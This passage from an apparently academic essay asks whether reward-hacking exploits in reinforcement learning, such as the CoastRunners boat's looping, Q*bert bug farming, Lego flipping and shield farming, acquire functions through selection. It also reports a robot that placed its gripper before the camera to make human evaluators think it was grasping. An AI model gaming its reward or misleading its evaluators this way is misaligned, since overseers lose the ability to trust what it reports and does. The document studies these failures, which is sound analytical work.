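Here θ_i is a member's value for some trait, q_i is its share of the population, and q′_i is its share afterwards. The left-hand part, usually called selection, is the change due to some members gaining share. The right-hand part is the change due to the members themselves changing.

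For example, suppose one network turns into the lagoon on 20 percent of its visits and another does so on 40 percent, for an average of 30 percent. If the second leaves three copies for every one the first leaves, the average rises to 35 percent, and all of the change is selection. If neither is copied but each learns to turn in on an extra 5 percent of its visits, the average also rises to 35 percent, but without any selection.

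From this equation Frank obtains a general law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force, f, is how steeply performance improves as the parameters change. The metric, M, determines how far the parameters move in response. The bias, b, covers other directed changes, such as momentum from earlier updates, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M describes how much the population varies, because selection can't shift a trait that is identical in every member. In plain gradient descent, M is a step size that a programmer chose.

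Frank points out that M, f and the other terms are enough to work out how far the average moves, so also knowing each member's share adds nothing to that calculation. He concludes that the law applies equally to the average of a population and to a single set of parameters. M and f come from variation among the members in the first case and from another source, such as a calculation at a single point, in the second.

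This doesn't show that the boat's training is a form of selection. Frank himself says that the law is not an empirical hypothesis. The Price equation defines a member's fitness as its new share divided by its old one, so it is true of any change in shares, such as a change in the shares of hard and soft rocks on a beach. Because the equation can't fail to fit, its fit is not evidence that two processes work in the same way.

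The example of the two networks also suggests a more specific objection. If OpenAI trained one network, that network made up 100 percent of the population both before and after each update. The selection part of Price's equation is then zero, and the other part accounts for the whole update. Frank avoids this result by letting the variation in a population shrink to a single point, or by choosing M in some other way. That is legitimate mathematics, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI's training involved an actual population.

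The result is different if we count behaviors, rather than networks, as the members of the population. When looping goes from 1 percent to 99 percent of the boat's choices, its share of the population changes, and that change counts as selection. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) suggests this view, observing that a single policy-gradient agent can be seen as an evolving population of abstract agents, each of which always makes the same choice. But these agents are only abstract. The computer holds one network with a 99 percent probability of choosing to loop, rather than 99 looping agents and one that finishes.

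Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, a working paper on equations of this family, warns against reading too much into them. A shift from one type to another may happen through reproduction, but also through replacement, imitation, reform or a change in how someone classifies things. The same part of the equation can represent any of these, so whoever applies it has to say which one changes the shares. In the boat's case, the shares change through an adjustment to the network's parameters.

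The form of the equation requires little. Even the plain gradient fits it if we define the "fitness" of a behavior as p_i(r_i − r̄) instead of r_i. The informative part of the comparison is therefore the quantity that takes the place of fitness. For the boat, this is the reward that the behavior earned when the agent tried it, and that reward helps cause the behavior to spread or decline. If finishing had earned 1.3 in the example instead of 1.0, finishing would have spread and looping would have declined. Natural selection and training both depend on past results in this way, but the equation gives no reason to think that both involve copying.

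### Where deep networks depart from the equation

The derivation above gives every behavior its own logit, which can move independently of the others. A deep network instead computes the logits using many of the same parameters for every behavior. An update that makes the boat more likely to turn left at the lagoon may also make it more likely to turn left at a bend where doing so earns nothing. A behavior can therefore become more likely without having earned any reward, because it shares parameters with one that did.

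Hennes and colleagues designed a learning method to bring networks closer to the replicator equation. It changes only one line of an ordinary policy-gradient program, and it learned faster than the plain gradient in several card games. But they prove that it applies the natural gradient only at the softmax step. It uses the ordinary gradient through the rest of the network, so the shared parameters still have their effect.

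This difference may not matter much, because something similar happens in animals. One gene often affects several traits, and biologists still call it natural selection when a harmless or even harmful trait spreads because the same gene produces a useful one.

Networks also lack discrete units that get passed on. No parameter in the boat's network is "for" looping in the way that a version of a gene might be for stripes. But biologists also study traits that vary continuously, such as height, without knowing the genes involved. Their equation for this, which Frank takes as his model for Mf, uses averages and how traits vary together. However, it requires a population whose members differ and whose offspring resemble them, and a single network isn't a population.

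The most obvious difference from natural selection is that training calculates a gradient to determine which way to change the parameters. Mutations occur without regard to whether they would be useful, and most of the useless ones disappear. Training avoids most of this waste, which Hull and his colleagues thought characteristic of selection.

In reinforcement learning, however, the program can't compute a slope until the boat has tried something. The policy draws its actions at random, and the program can work out a direction only after some of them have earned more than others. The actions are therefore blind trials, and the calculation comes in when the program turns their results into new parameters. Training on labeled pictures, as with AlexNet, needs no such trials. For a theory of function, the question is whether looping became more common because earlier looping earned points, and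 this can happen through a computed slope.

Barzdukas and colleagues provide some experimental evidence on whether a real network contains behaviors that compete. They trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, about equally often. "Alice" answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The probability of answering as Alice rose to nearly 100 percent. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40 percent to zero, even though the questions were the same apart from the label.

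In a larger version with six labels and 20 characters, each of which answered questions with three of the labels, the researchers trained on three labels. The one character that used all three took over, as the replicator equation predicts, even though all the characters shared the parameters of a single network. But the researchers had deliberately built separate behaviors into the model before reinforcement learning began. A boat that started with random steering had neither a looper nor a racer already built in, and one that started by imitating people had at most the racer.

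### Copies that training does make

Training a network often involves copying, even when the update itself does not. Engineers save checkpoints, files containing all of the network's parameters, so that they can resume after a crash or compare stages of training. A checkpoint easily passes Millikan's test for a copy, because if the network's parameters had been different, the numbers in the file would have been different too.

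Most checkpoints have no descendants, though. If an engineer saves 20 of them, tests each and keeps the one with the highest score, that is only sorting in Kingsbury's sense. It would become selection by her standard if the engineer started several new runs from the best checkpoint, kept the best result, and repeated the process. The loop would then have ancestors in the strict sense, and it would have outcompeted other versions because of the points it earned. Clark and Amodei don't mention doing this.

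DQN, the Atari-playing program that Butlin discusses, also copies its network during training. It estimates future reward with a second network, whose parameters stay fixed until the program periodically replaces them with those of the network that is learning. Frank compares this to the inheritance of acquired traits. This copying involves no competition either, because the program copies the learning network on schedule, whether or not that network has been doing well.

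Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, the year after OpenAI's report on the boat, does involve both copying and competition. Several networks learn in parallel by ordinary gradient updates. Periodically, the program replaces a network that is doing badly with a copy of one that is doing well, then varies some of the copy's settings. Frank says such methods combine the wide search of a population with the efficiency of gradients.

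If OpenAI had trained its boat this way and copies of a network that looped had replaced networks that didn't, the case for a direct function would be strong even for those who insist on reproduction. The looping network would have been copied because its looping scored well. Copying would explain only why the loop spread, since gradient updates would first have developed it within one network. But selection also explains only the spread of a zebra's stripes, which mutation first produced.

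### Exploits that did evolve

Some researchers train game-playing programs by a procedure that looks much more like evolution. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter applied a simple version of a method called evolution strategies to eight Atari games. In each round, their program made 798 variants of the current network by adding random noise to its 1.7 million parameters, and each variant played one game. Without using a gradient, the program then averaged the 50 highest-scoring variants, giving more weight to the better ones, and started the next round from this average.

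Two of the results, both from Q\*bert, are exploits as striking as the boat's. In this game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their color and avoiding enemies. One agent gathered some points and then stopped progressing through the level. Instead, it waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but got enough points for the enemy to earn a new one, and it did this again and again.

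Another agent found a bug in Q\*bert. After completing the first level, the agent hopped about seemingly at random, and the game started to flash and award huge numbers of points instead of moving on to the next level. The best of the three long training runs averaged about 263,000 points over 30 test games, although the trick failed in 22 of them. The other two runs averaged about 17,000 and 5,000 points.

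Here variants competed. Networks that scored badly had no influence on the next round, and those that did well passed on some of what made them different. This is much closer to Ringer's example of breeding from the dogs that sit than the boat's training was. It also has the alternation that Hull and his colleagues require, in which success in one round affects what gets copied into the next.

The inheritance is unusual, however, because each new generation descends from an average of 50 networks. Under the program's weighting, the best of the 798 networks contributes about 8 percent of that average, so any unusual feature it has is much diluted in the next generation. The average may also behave unlike any of the networks in it. Kingsbury's conditions allow for this because they require only some systematic resemblance that depends on the parent, but a theorist who wanted faithful copies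 might not be satisfied.

OpenAI's version of evolution strategies, published in 2017, makes the boundary even harder to draw, because it can be described both as a contest among variants and as a way of calculating a gradient. It also creates hundreds of noisy variants and ranks them by their scores. But it tests each random change together with its exact opposite, and uses the rankings to estimate which direction of change raises the score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues show that this estimate has the same form as a well-known policy gradient, and they call the method equivalent to one. The difference is that the noise is in the network's parameters instead of its actions.

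One response is that these variants were never a population in the relevant sense. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) distinguishes natural selection, which changes the frequencies of types, from some evolution strategies, which use a population only to adjust the center or spread of a distribution and then draw new variants from it. These strategies do not keep track of any type from one round to the next. On this view, the program uses the 798 networks only to work out where to move the distribution, and then discards them. This seems right about OpenAI's version, but it is less clearly right about the simpler one, where the next network is made only from the winners.

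*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, contains purer cases of selection. It collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In a typical experiment, a computer copies a digital genome, makes random changes to the copies, scores the results with a fitness function, and breeds from the best, as a horse breeder does with the fastest horses. The collection treats these as real instances of evolution, not just simulations of it.

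In one of the anecdotes, a researcher evolved programs to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land. The fitness function favored programs that put little force on the plane. Evolution produced programs that would have destroyed a real aircraft. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the programs received a perfect score.

Nobody wanted this behavior, but it meets even the strictest conditions for a function. If earlier programs overflowed the calculation, got high scores for doing so and left more copies than their rivals for that reason, then the behavior's function is to overflow the calculation. A selected-effects theorist could deny this only by making functions depend on the researcher's wishes, which the theory excludes. Being an exploit therefore doesn't prevent the boat's loop from having a direct function. If the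 loop lacks one, the reason must be that OpenAI's training, as far as anyone knows, adjusted one network and did not breed from many.

### What each account of function can take from this

Butlin, Shea and others who think that learning is enough to give a behavior a function don't need the replicator equation, since they never claimed that anything in a learning agent reproduces. But they can use it to make precise their claim that looping persists because of the reward it earned. In the simple case, we can calculate how fast a behavior with a reward of 1.2 displaces one with a reward of 1.0, and what would happen if the rewards were reversed. Under the plain gradient, though, reward explains why both kinds of loop displaced finishing but not why clockwise loops displaced anticlockwise ones. That is a reason for care, since it shows that not everything that spreads during training does so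 because of its effects.

Those who require copying can accept all of the mathematics without changing their view. Replication and adjustment can produce the same curve, as the example of the two networks showed, so the curve can't show that anything reproduced. But they have to accept that the function of an exploit may depend on the training method. A boat bred from many networks and a boat trained by gradient updates could steer identically, and only the first boat's looping would have a direct function. Millikan wouldn't find this strange, because she already holds that two identical hearts can differ in function if one of them came together by accident. OpenAI's evolution strategies are a more awkward case, because they are both a contest among copies and an estimate of a gradient. Someone who thinks copying makes the difference has to say which of these descriptions counts.

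For Garson, whether a policy update is a form of selection depends on whether the boat's tendencies compete for a common resource. The replicator equation doesn't help answer this, because it also holds for Lewontin's two strains of bacteria, which never affect each other.

The plain gradient is more useful to Garson because it departs from the equation. Its extra factor reflects how the tendencies compete for the chance to steer, and it lets the more common loop increase its lead over an equally good one. This supports Garson's view that tendencies can crowd one another out, although in this example the winner succeeds because it started ahead, not because it does anything better.

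## Which effects of the exploits were selected for

Besides scoring, the boat that OpenAI trained caught fire, ran into other boats and drove the wrong way, and training strengthened the network that did all of this. Experiments like Fodor's green marble could show which of these effects training selected for.

### Sorting the boat's effects

Each test would change one feature of the game and train new agents on the altered version.

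| What the boat did | Change to the game before retraining | Result that would suggest selection for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit the targets | Targets fall over as before but add no points | New agents stop seeking them out |
| Timed its circle | Targets take half as long again to reappear | Laps lengthen to match |
| Caught fire | Boats cannot burn | New agents circle less or score less |
| Hit other boats | Other boats pass through the agent's boat | New agents circle less or score less |
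| Drove the wrong way | The race runs in the opposite direction, but the lagoon stays the same | The circling reverses too |

Hitting the targets is the easiest effect to classify as selected for, because a boat had no other way to score. If the targets didn't reappear, agents trained from scratch should leave the lagoon after hitting all three.

Training could have favored laps timed to the targets' return over both slower and faster ones. Suppose a lap passes three targets, each worth 1 point, and each reappears 10 seconds after it is hit. A boat that takes 10 seconds per lap earns 3 points every 10 seconds, and one that takes 12 seconds earns 3 points every 12. A boat that takes 8 seconds returns too early and scores only on every second lap, so it earns 3 points every 16 seconds. But a boat that turns as tightly as it can might happen to take 10 seconds per lap, and then the timing would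 be a coincidence.

Changing the delay, for example to 15 seconds, would separate these possibilities. A boat that kept to ten-second laps would then score only every 20 seconds, so agents that learn to time their laps should slow down or circle more widely. Doubling the delay would be a poor choice, because a boat doing ten-second laps would score on every second pass and earn as much as one doing 20-second laps.

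Fire is probably a side effect of circling, but nobody has reported how it affects the boat in CoastRunners. If it slows the boat down, agents trained in a version of the game without fire should circle just as readily and score more. Fire would then be a drawback of circling that the points outweighed. If agents trained without fire scored less, fire must have been helping in some way that isn't obvious.

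Collisions could help by knocking the boat back toward a target. Letting the other boats pass through the agent's boat would test this, because it removes the collisions without changing anything else about the agent's driving. Comparing the rewards from laps with and without collisions wouldn't be enough, because a faster boat might both crash more often and hit more targets.

Driving the wrong way is different, because circling partly requires it. To return to the first target, the boat must head back along the course during each circle, so turning back contributes to the score. The fact that the race rules make this the wrong direction contributes nothing. If OpenAI had reversed the race and left the lagoon unchanged, the boat would presumably have circled as before, and a different half of each circle would have been the wrong way.

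Researchers would need several runs of each version. The comparison of clockwise and anticlockwise loops suggested that an accident early in training can determine which of two equally good behaviors an agent learns, so researchers could conclude very little from a single boat that circled the other way.

### A boat race on a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a version of CoastRunners small enough to work out by hand. The boat moves one cell at a time around a ring of eight cells, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. It gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, and it loses 1 point on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps.

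The researchers wanted the boat to sail clockwise laps as fast as possible. They measured this separately from the reward, as the boat's clockwise motion minus its anticlockwise motion, and hid the measure from the agent. Only the reward affected training, so this performance measure represents what designers want but have not written down.

The boat can cheat by stepping onto an arrow cell, stepping back and repeating this. Entering an arrow cell earns 3 points, and each step loses 1. A proper lap takes eight steps and enters four arrow cells, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. Stepping on and off an arrow cell takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, which is also half a point per step. Over a full episode, each behavior earns 50 points.

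Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps: A2C, which uses a policy gradient, and Rainbow, an extension of DQN. Both learned to earn a high reward by moving back and forth instead of completing the race. The reported results are averages over the best 15 of 20 runs. The researchers didn't blame the algorithms for the failure, since the algorithms had no information indicating that this behavior was unwanted.

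Dithering earned exactly as much reward as sailing laps, so this is a weaker case for a function than CoastRunners, where the loop earned more than ordinary racing. Reward explains why the agents entered arrow cells in the right direction, since aimless wandering earned less, but not why they dithered rather than sailed laps. More likely, they dithered because that was easier to discover, requiring the right move in two cells rather than eight.

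### Why going round in circles can pay

Leike and colleagues say the loophole exists because the reward is not potential-based. The term comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), in which Ng, Harada and Russell asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing which policies are best.

Their rule extends the simple version described earlier by giving a number, the potential Φ, to every state instead of every position. A state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, such as the boat's position and which targets are standing. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the designer adds

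F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay (0.9 in the earlier DQN example). Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward equals the change in potential.

Take a loop through three states with potentials of 10, 12 and 15. The boat gains 2 on the first move and 3 on the second, then loses 5 when it returns to the start. The same happens with any other numbers, because every potential in the loop appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

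[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

Three targets worth 1 point each earn the boat 3 points per lap, or 60 over 20 laps. No potential function can produce these rewards, because the boat ends each lap in the state where it started, and the potential of that state would have to be 3 higher than itself.

If the score on the screen is part of the state, the state isn't the same, because the score has gone up by 3. The score can then serve as the potential, and every point is a rise in potential. But for tasks that end, the guarantee also needs a rule about the final state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that designers normally set the potential there to zero. A boat that had collected 60 points would then lose all 60 on the last step, and the loop would again earn nothing, whereas CoastRunners lets players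 keep their points.

With discounting, the extra rewards around a loop don't add up to exactly zero, and single steps can still pay. What matters is the total over a whole episode. After T steps it is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term is zero if the episode ends in a final state, and it shrinks toward zero if the episode goes on indefinitely. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy receives the same amount, so the extra reward can't make circling better than finishing if it wasn't better already.

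*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the theorem's converse: if an extra reward is not potential-based, there is some task in which no policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it. This does not mean that such rewards always cause trouble. In many games, points for targets along the route probably help an agent learn to race.

The result about loops helps in applying the contribution condition. If an undiscounted extra reward is potential-based, its total over a closed loop is zero, so that total can't explain the loop's success. Training may keep a loop because of a reward that is not potential-based, since the loop can collect more of it on every lap.

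### Changing only the form of the bonus

The theorem is about which policies are best, and training does not always find those. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared the two kinds of reward in an experiment close to the tests proposed for the boat. Their agents had 324 steps to cross a nine-by-nine grid and reach a goal in the far corner. One set of maps had a wall with a single gap in the way, and the other had a strip of deadly lava. Agents earned up to 1 for reaching the goal, and slower agents earned less.

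Both bonuses depended on the straight-line distance to the goal and rewarded the agent for moving closer. The potential-based bonus also penalized the agent for moving away, while the "naive" bonus did not. Training used the same learning algorithm, a policy-gradient method called PPO, with the same settings for both bonuses.

None of the 20 agents trained with the naive bonus learned the task, and when the researchers had them always take their most probable action, nearly every episode contained a loop. In episodes that ran out of time, agents collected 11.0 to 11.5 in naive bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under the potential-based version. Over training, agents with the potential-based bonus averaged a success rate of about 90 percent on the wall maps and 45 percent on the lava maps.

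Looping became the dominant behavior when moving away from the goal was no longer penalized, which is good evidence that the bonus selected for repeatedly approaching the goal. There is no comparable evidence for CoastRunners.

The same experiments produced loops that are much harder to explain. In one condition, the potential depended on the shortest route around the wall, and the agents saw a smaller part of the grid. Three of ten agents never learned the task and looped in every test episode, even though the bonus was potential-based. Khabibullaev and Dandekar plausibly attributed this to discounting, which made their potential give a small bonus on every step, even to an agent that stood still, and a larger bonus farther from the goal. In the failed runs, agents that ran out of time had collected more undiscounted reward than agents that reached the goal.

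Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore shifted the potential by a constant, which turned the small bonus into a small penalty. If the bonus had been sustaining the loops, the loops should have disappeared. Two of ten new agents still looped and never learned, whereas none of the agents trained without shaping failed this way. Ten runs are too few to settle much, but they conclude that the small bonus alone does not explain the failures. A loop that earns reward may have some other cause, even if it looks like a behavior that training kept for that reward.

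### Four more exploits

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported a loop like the boat's 18 years earlier, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their simulated rider learns first to balance and then to reach a goal. In the first experiments, the rider earned reward for driving toward the goal and lost nothing for driving away from it. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, according to a passage Klassen quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

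Klassen simplifies the example to four places in a row with a goal at the end. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. Moving one place forward and back earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so a rider that does this for long enough collects more than 100. If the bonus were instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 from each place to the next, the backward move would subtract the 3 points again, and the round trip would lose 2.

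Training selected the bicycle's circling because part of every circle brought the rider closer to the goal. Riding away earned no reward directly, but it allowed the rider to approach again. The stretch of the boat's circle that runs against the course has the same role.

In the second case, a simulated robot learned to trick the people who judged it. Paul Christiano and colleagues trained it in 2017 on human feedback. People compared short video clips, and the training program learned from their choices which behavior to reward. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that it placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

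Training here probably selected for looking like a successful grasp from the camera's position. The evaluators meant to choose grasping, but the robot was affected only by the choices they made from the video. OpenAI's remedy also served as a rough test of this explanation. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to give evaluators a better sense of depth, and this dealt with the problem. Once evaluators could better distinguish apparent grasps from real ones, training no longer rewarded the trick.

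In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues trained another robot to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the robot was not touching the block. Krakovna and colleagues report that the robot flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. The effect selected for was raising that face.

If both blocks are, say, 3 centimeters tall, the red block's bottom face is 3 centimeters above the table whether the block is flipped over or stacked correctly on the blue one. As in the gridworld, reward alone would not favor the exploit over the intended behavior. Flipping earned more reward than leaving the block alone, and it was easier to learn than lifting and stacking. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.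 Retraining with those requirements would show whether the robot could learn to stack at all, or whether flipping had been the only rewarded behavior it could learn.

The last case comes from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit. The aim is to win, but the default reward also increases with damage dealt and enemy units killed. Some enemies have shields that recover when nobody attacks them. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that let the shields regenerate in order to damage them again.

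Training selected for dealing damage, and letting the shields recover was a means of dealing more of it, much as the boat's circuit gave the targets time to reappear. The cycle increases the total reward only if damage to shields is rewarded and their recovery is not penalized. A designer could subtract reward for every point of shield that an enemy regains. Damaging and restoring a shield would then cancel out, and if the agents still waited, something other than damage would have to explain it. The benchmark also offers a simpler reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, but that would be a less useful comparison, since agents might stop waiting under it because they had learned very little.

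### When reward follows by chance

In all these exploits the behavior caused the reward, but reward can also follow a behavior that had nothing to do with it. In 1948 Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage and gave them food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of his eight birds developed a distinct habit. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner called this superstition. He thought the food strengthened whatever a bird happened to be doing when the food arrived, which made the bird more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feeding.

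If Skinner was right, the pigeon's turning was reinforced but does not have the function of getting food. Millikan's second clause requires the behavior to have caused the effect, and the earlier turns came before food without producing it.

The policy-gradient formula given earlier can also produce superstitions, because it multiplies each update by the reward that followed, whatever caused that reward. Suppose the boat can swerve left or right just before a target and hits it for 3 points either way. At first it chooses each side half the time. With the step size from the earlier example, one swerve to the left raises the probability of swerving left to about 68 percent, and a second raises it to about 77 percent, even though the swerves added nothing to the score.

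Over many runs these accidents cancel out. If the boat swerves left with probability p, a left swerve raises the log-odds of swerving left by 3α(1 − p) and a right swerve lowers them by 3αp. Weighted by how often each happens, the average change is 3αp(1 − p) − 3α(1 − p)p = 0. Any one boat can still drift into a habit. The CoastRunners boat's collisions or some oddity in its path may have arisen this way, which is another reason to train more than one boat.

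Later research cast doubt on Skinner's explanation of his pigeons' behavior. In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded what the birds did throughout the interval between feedings. The birds did various things early in the interval, but eventually they came to peck as the food came due. Some had previously spent those last seconds with their heads in the food opening. Food had regularly followed this habit, so accidental reinforcement should have preserved it, but pecking replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag thought that the regular feeding brought out behavior that pigeons already had for dealing with food.

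On this reading, pecking may well get its function from natural selection rather than from what happened in the cage. A trained program could likewise circle for reasons that predate its rewards, for example because its untrained network kept pressing the same key.

Psychologists use a standard test called a yoked control to check whether a behavior depends on the rewards it produces. The researchers would train a second boat by rewarding it at exactly the moments when the first boat earned rewards, regardless of what the second boat was doing. If the second boat also settled into the lagoon and circled there, the points would explain little of why the first boat circled. This result seems very unlikely for a loop timed to three reappearing targets, but less unlikely for simple circling.

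### Targets, score or reward

When the boat knocks down a target, the game adds points, the score on the screen changes, the digit-reading network outputs a higher number, and the training program receives a reward and adjusts the policy. Even if training did select the loop for its effects, that leaves open whether the relevant effect was hitting targets, raising the score or triggering reward.

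One way to identify which effect was selected for is to imagine breaking the chain at different points. If the displayed score froze, the boat could go on hitting targets and earning points, but training would not strengthen any behavior. If the digit reader falsely reported a rise, training would strengthen whatever the boat had just done. One could argue that the loop was selected for triggering reward, because the update depends directly only on the last link.

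Every behavior that reward strengthens triggers reward, so calling that its function does not distinguish the boat's circling from the racing it would have learned in a game that rewarded racing. In biology, one could equally say that hearts, stripes and eyes all have the function of leaving more offspring. They all contribute to that, but someone who asks what a heart is for wants to know how it contributes, which is by pumping blood.

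Karen Neander discussed a similar hypothetical case in 1995, in which a mutation changes the hemoglobin of antelopes. The changed hemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelopes live on higher ground. Selection favors the mutation for all three effects, because each effect brings about the next. This is close to Millikan's idea that a trait has a series of functions. By the same reasoning, training could have selected the loop for hitting targets, for raising the score by hitting them, and for triggering reward by raising the score.

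Neander thought that the most specific thing the trait itself does still has priority over the other effects in such a series. For the boat's loop, that is hitting the targets as they reappear. The game, the digit reader and the training program produce the other effects.

Philosophers also disagree about how to describe what a behavior is directed at. A frog snaps at flies, but it will snap at almost any small dark thing that moves. Neander held that the function of the frog's visual system is to detect small dark moving things, while Millikan held that its function concerns food. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as green blocks, so we can similarly ask whether the boat learned to hit targets or to drive at green patches on the screen. New agents would probably learn just as well with blue targets, which suggests that color played no part in what earned points, even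 if the trained boat uses it to steer. In that case, driving at green would be how this boat hits targets, rather than a competing candidate for the function of its behavior.

One link in the chain can also occur without another, and then the choice between them is a question of fact rather than description. Suppose that flames drifting across the screen sometimes covered part of the score, and the digit reader misread a 3 as an 8. Burning would then have triggered reward without adding points. If this happened often enough, training would have selected for burning, and the fire would not be a side effect. There is no sign that this happened, but OpenAI could have checked by comparing the rewards it recorded with the game's actual score.

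An agent trained with reward may not seek reward, according to the argument that Ringer partly restates. This counts against another reason some people would give for choosing reward, which is that the agent is after it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to put the trash away, and this is likely to concern trash and bins rather than the button. The robot may then head for trash and never try to press the button itself. Similarly, the boat's network may respond to targets and the edges of the lagoon without representing reward.

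Training keeps the networks that earn the most reward, but this doesn't guarantee that those networks aim at reward. Evolution favored animals that left descendants, and most of those animals have no conception of descendants. A further argument is that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in some task is the only red object around, every agent that earns reward by reaching the goal also reaches a red object, and it might have learned to seek either the goal or red objects.

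In Sober's terms, that last step confuses "selection of" with "selection for". There is selection of agents that reach red objects, but redness doesn't cause the reward, so there is no selection for reaching red objects as such. Hitting targets does cause the reward, so there is selection for it. The argument is still right that training on reward leaves open what the finished agent aims at, as with the CoinRun agent that kept moving to the right.

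This removes one reason for ranking reward above the targets, but triggering reward can still be one of the loop's functions, just as a heart has no aims and still has the function of pumping. The argument applies best to policy gradients, since reward is less external to a network like DQN. Covering the score in the images the trained network receives would show a little about what guided the boat. If the boat steered exactly as before, the network had not been relying on those digits, even though its training had depended on them.

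## Whether the exploit is a malfunction, and what happens when training ends

On several of the accounts above, training gave the boat's circling the function of hitting targets. But OpenAI's researchers wanted an agent that could race. Whether the boat is malfunctioning depends on how far the intentions of the people who made it determine its function, and philosophers disagree about this even for simple objects like hammers and plates.

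### Whose purpose a made thing has

Theories of artifact function differ in how much weight they give to human intentions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Neander tied biological functions to natural selection, but she held that an artifact gets its function as soon as a designer or user selects it in the hope that it will have some effect. If someone picks up a shoe to pound in a nail, pounding is a function of the shoe from then on. By this standard, the trained boat had the function of racing as soon as OpenAI made it in the hope that it would race.

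Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from a use plan, a series of actions that leads to some goal, such as filling a coffee maker with water and grounds to get a cup of coffee. On their account, hoping that a thing will work is not enough to justify ascribing a function to it. The person ascribing the function must believe that the thing has the relevant capacity and that the plan works partly because of that capacity, and must be able to justify both beliefs. The designer must also have passed the plan and these beliefs on to others.

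The boat fits this theory awkwardly. Once the researchers had watched it circle, they could no longer justifiably believe that it could race. And nobody has reported that OpenAI gave the boat to other people with instructions for racing it. Still, Houkes and Vermaas allow for malfunction, because designers make mistakes and people can therefore follow the approved plan without reaching its goal. OpenAI's plan was presumably to train an agent on the score and get one that raced well. The boat failed at its purpose because the plan relied on a false assumption about the score.

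Beth Preston gives intentions a much smaller role. She holds that an artifact's proper function is the effect for which people keep reproducing artifacts of its kind. Plates are for holding food because that is why people keep making them. A plate under a potted plant is useful, but Preston counts this use as a function only in Cummins's causal-role sense. She also thinks intentions are products of this history, since only people who grow up among plates and potted plants think of putting one under the other.

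On Preston's view, it is hard to see how the boat could be for racing, because there was no line of earlier boats that people had reproduced for racing well. But if we apply the same standard to the circling instead of the whole agent, and if training counts as selection and reproduction, then the circling does what it was selected to do. Training has to count as reproduction because Preston takes her account of proper functions from Millikan, who requires copying.

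Many philosophers think a new invention can have a function before anyone has reproduced it. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, gives the example of the first zipper, which was for fastening two edges together even if an early version didn't work. But he also thinks intentions alone can't explain every function, because a totem pole can have the function of strengthening a group's identity without anyone intending it. He therefore requires, in a paradigm case, both that people reproduced things of that type partly because of an effect and that someone in control designs, makes or uses the particular object for that effect.

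By this test, the boat has no paradigm function. Racing would be a marginal function because OpenAI intended it but had no earlier racing boats to reproduce. Circling would also be marginal because, although training may have reproduced it for the points it earned, nobody intended it.

### A bad racer with a working loop

OpenAI made the agent to race, so the agent can fail at its purpose while its circling, a disposition that training built up inside it, still performs its own function. Suppose a family buys a dog to guard the house, and the dog learns to bark at the kitchen door because someone then feeds it. The barking isn't a malfunction, even though the dog may be useless as a guard.

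Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, similarly describes AI systems as having purposes that people impose at several levels, including training, deployment and the institutions that use the systems. These purposes can conflict, so a system can malfunction relative to its designers' intentions while still operating according to its actual structure.

Separating the agent from its circling doesn't remove every conflict. If the circling gets a derived function from OpenAI's combination of algorithm, game and score, then the circling itself is supposed to produce good racing. It may also have the function of hitting targets in the lagoon, and the boat can't do both at once.

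### Fagerberg's objection

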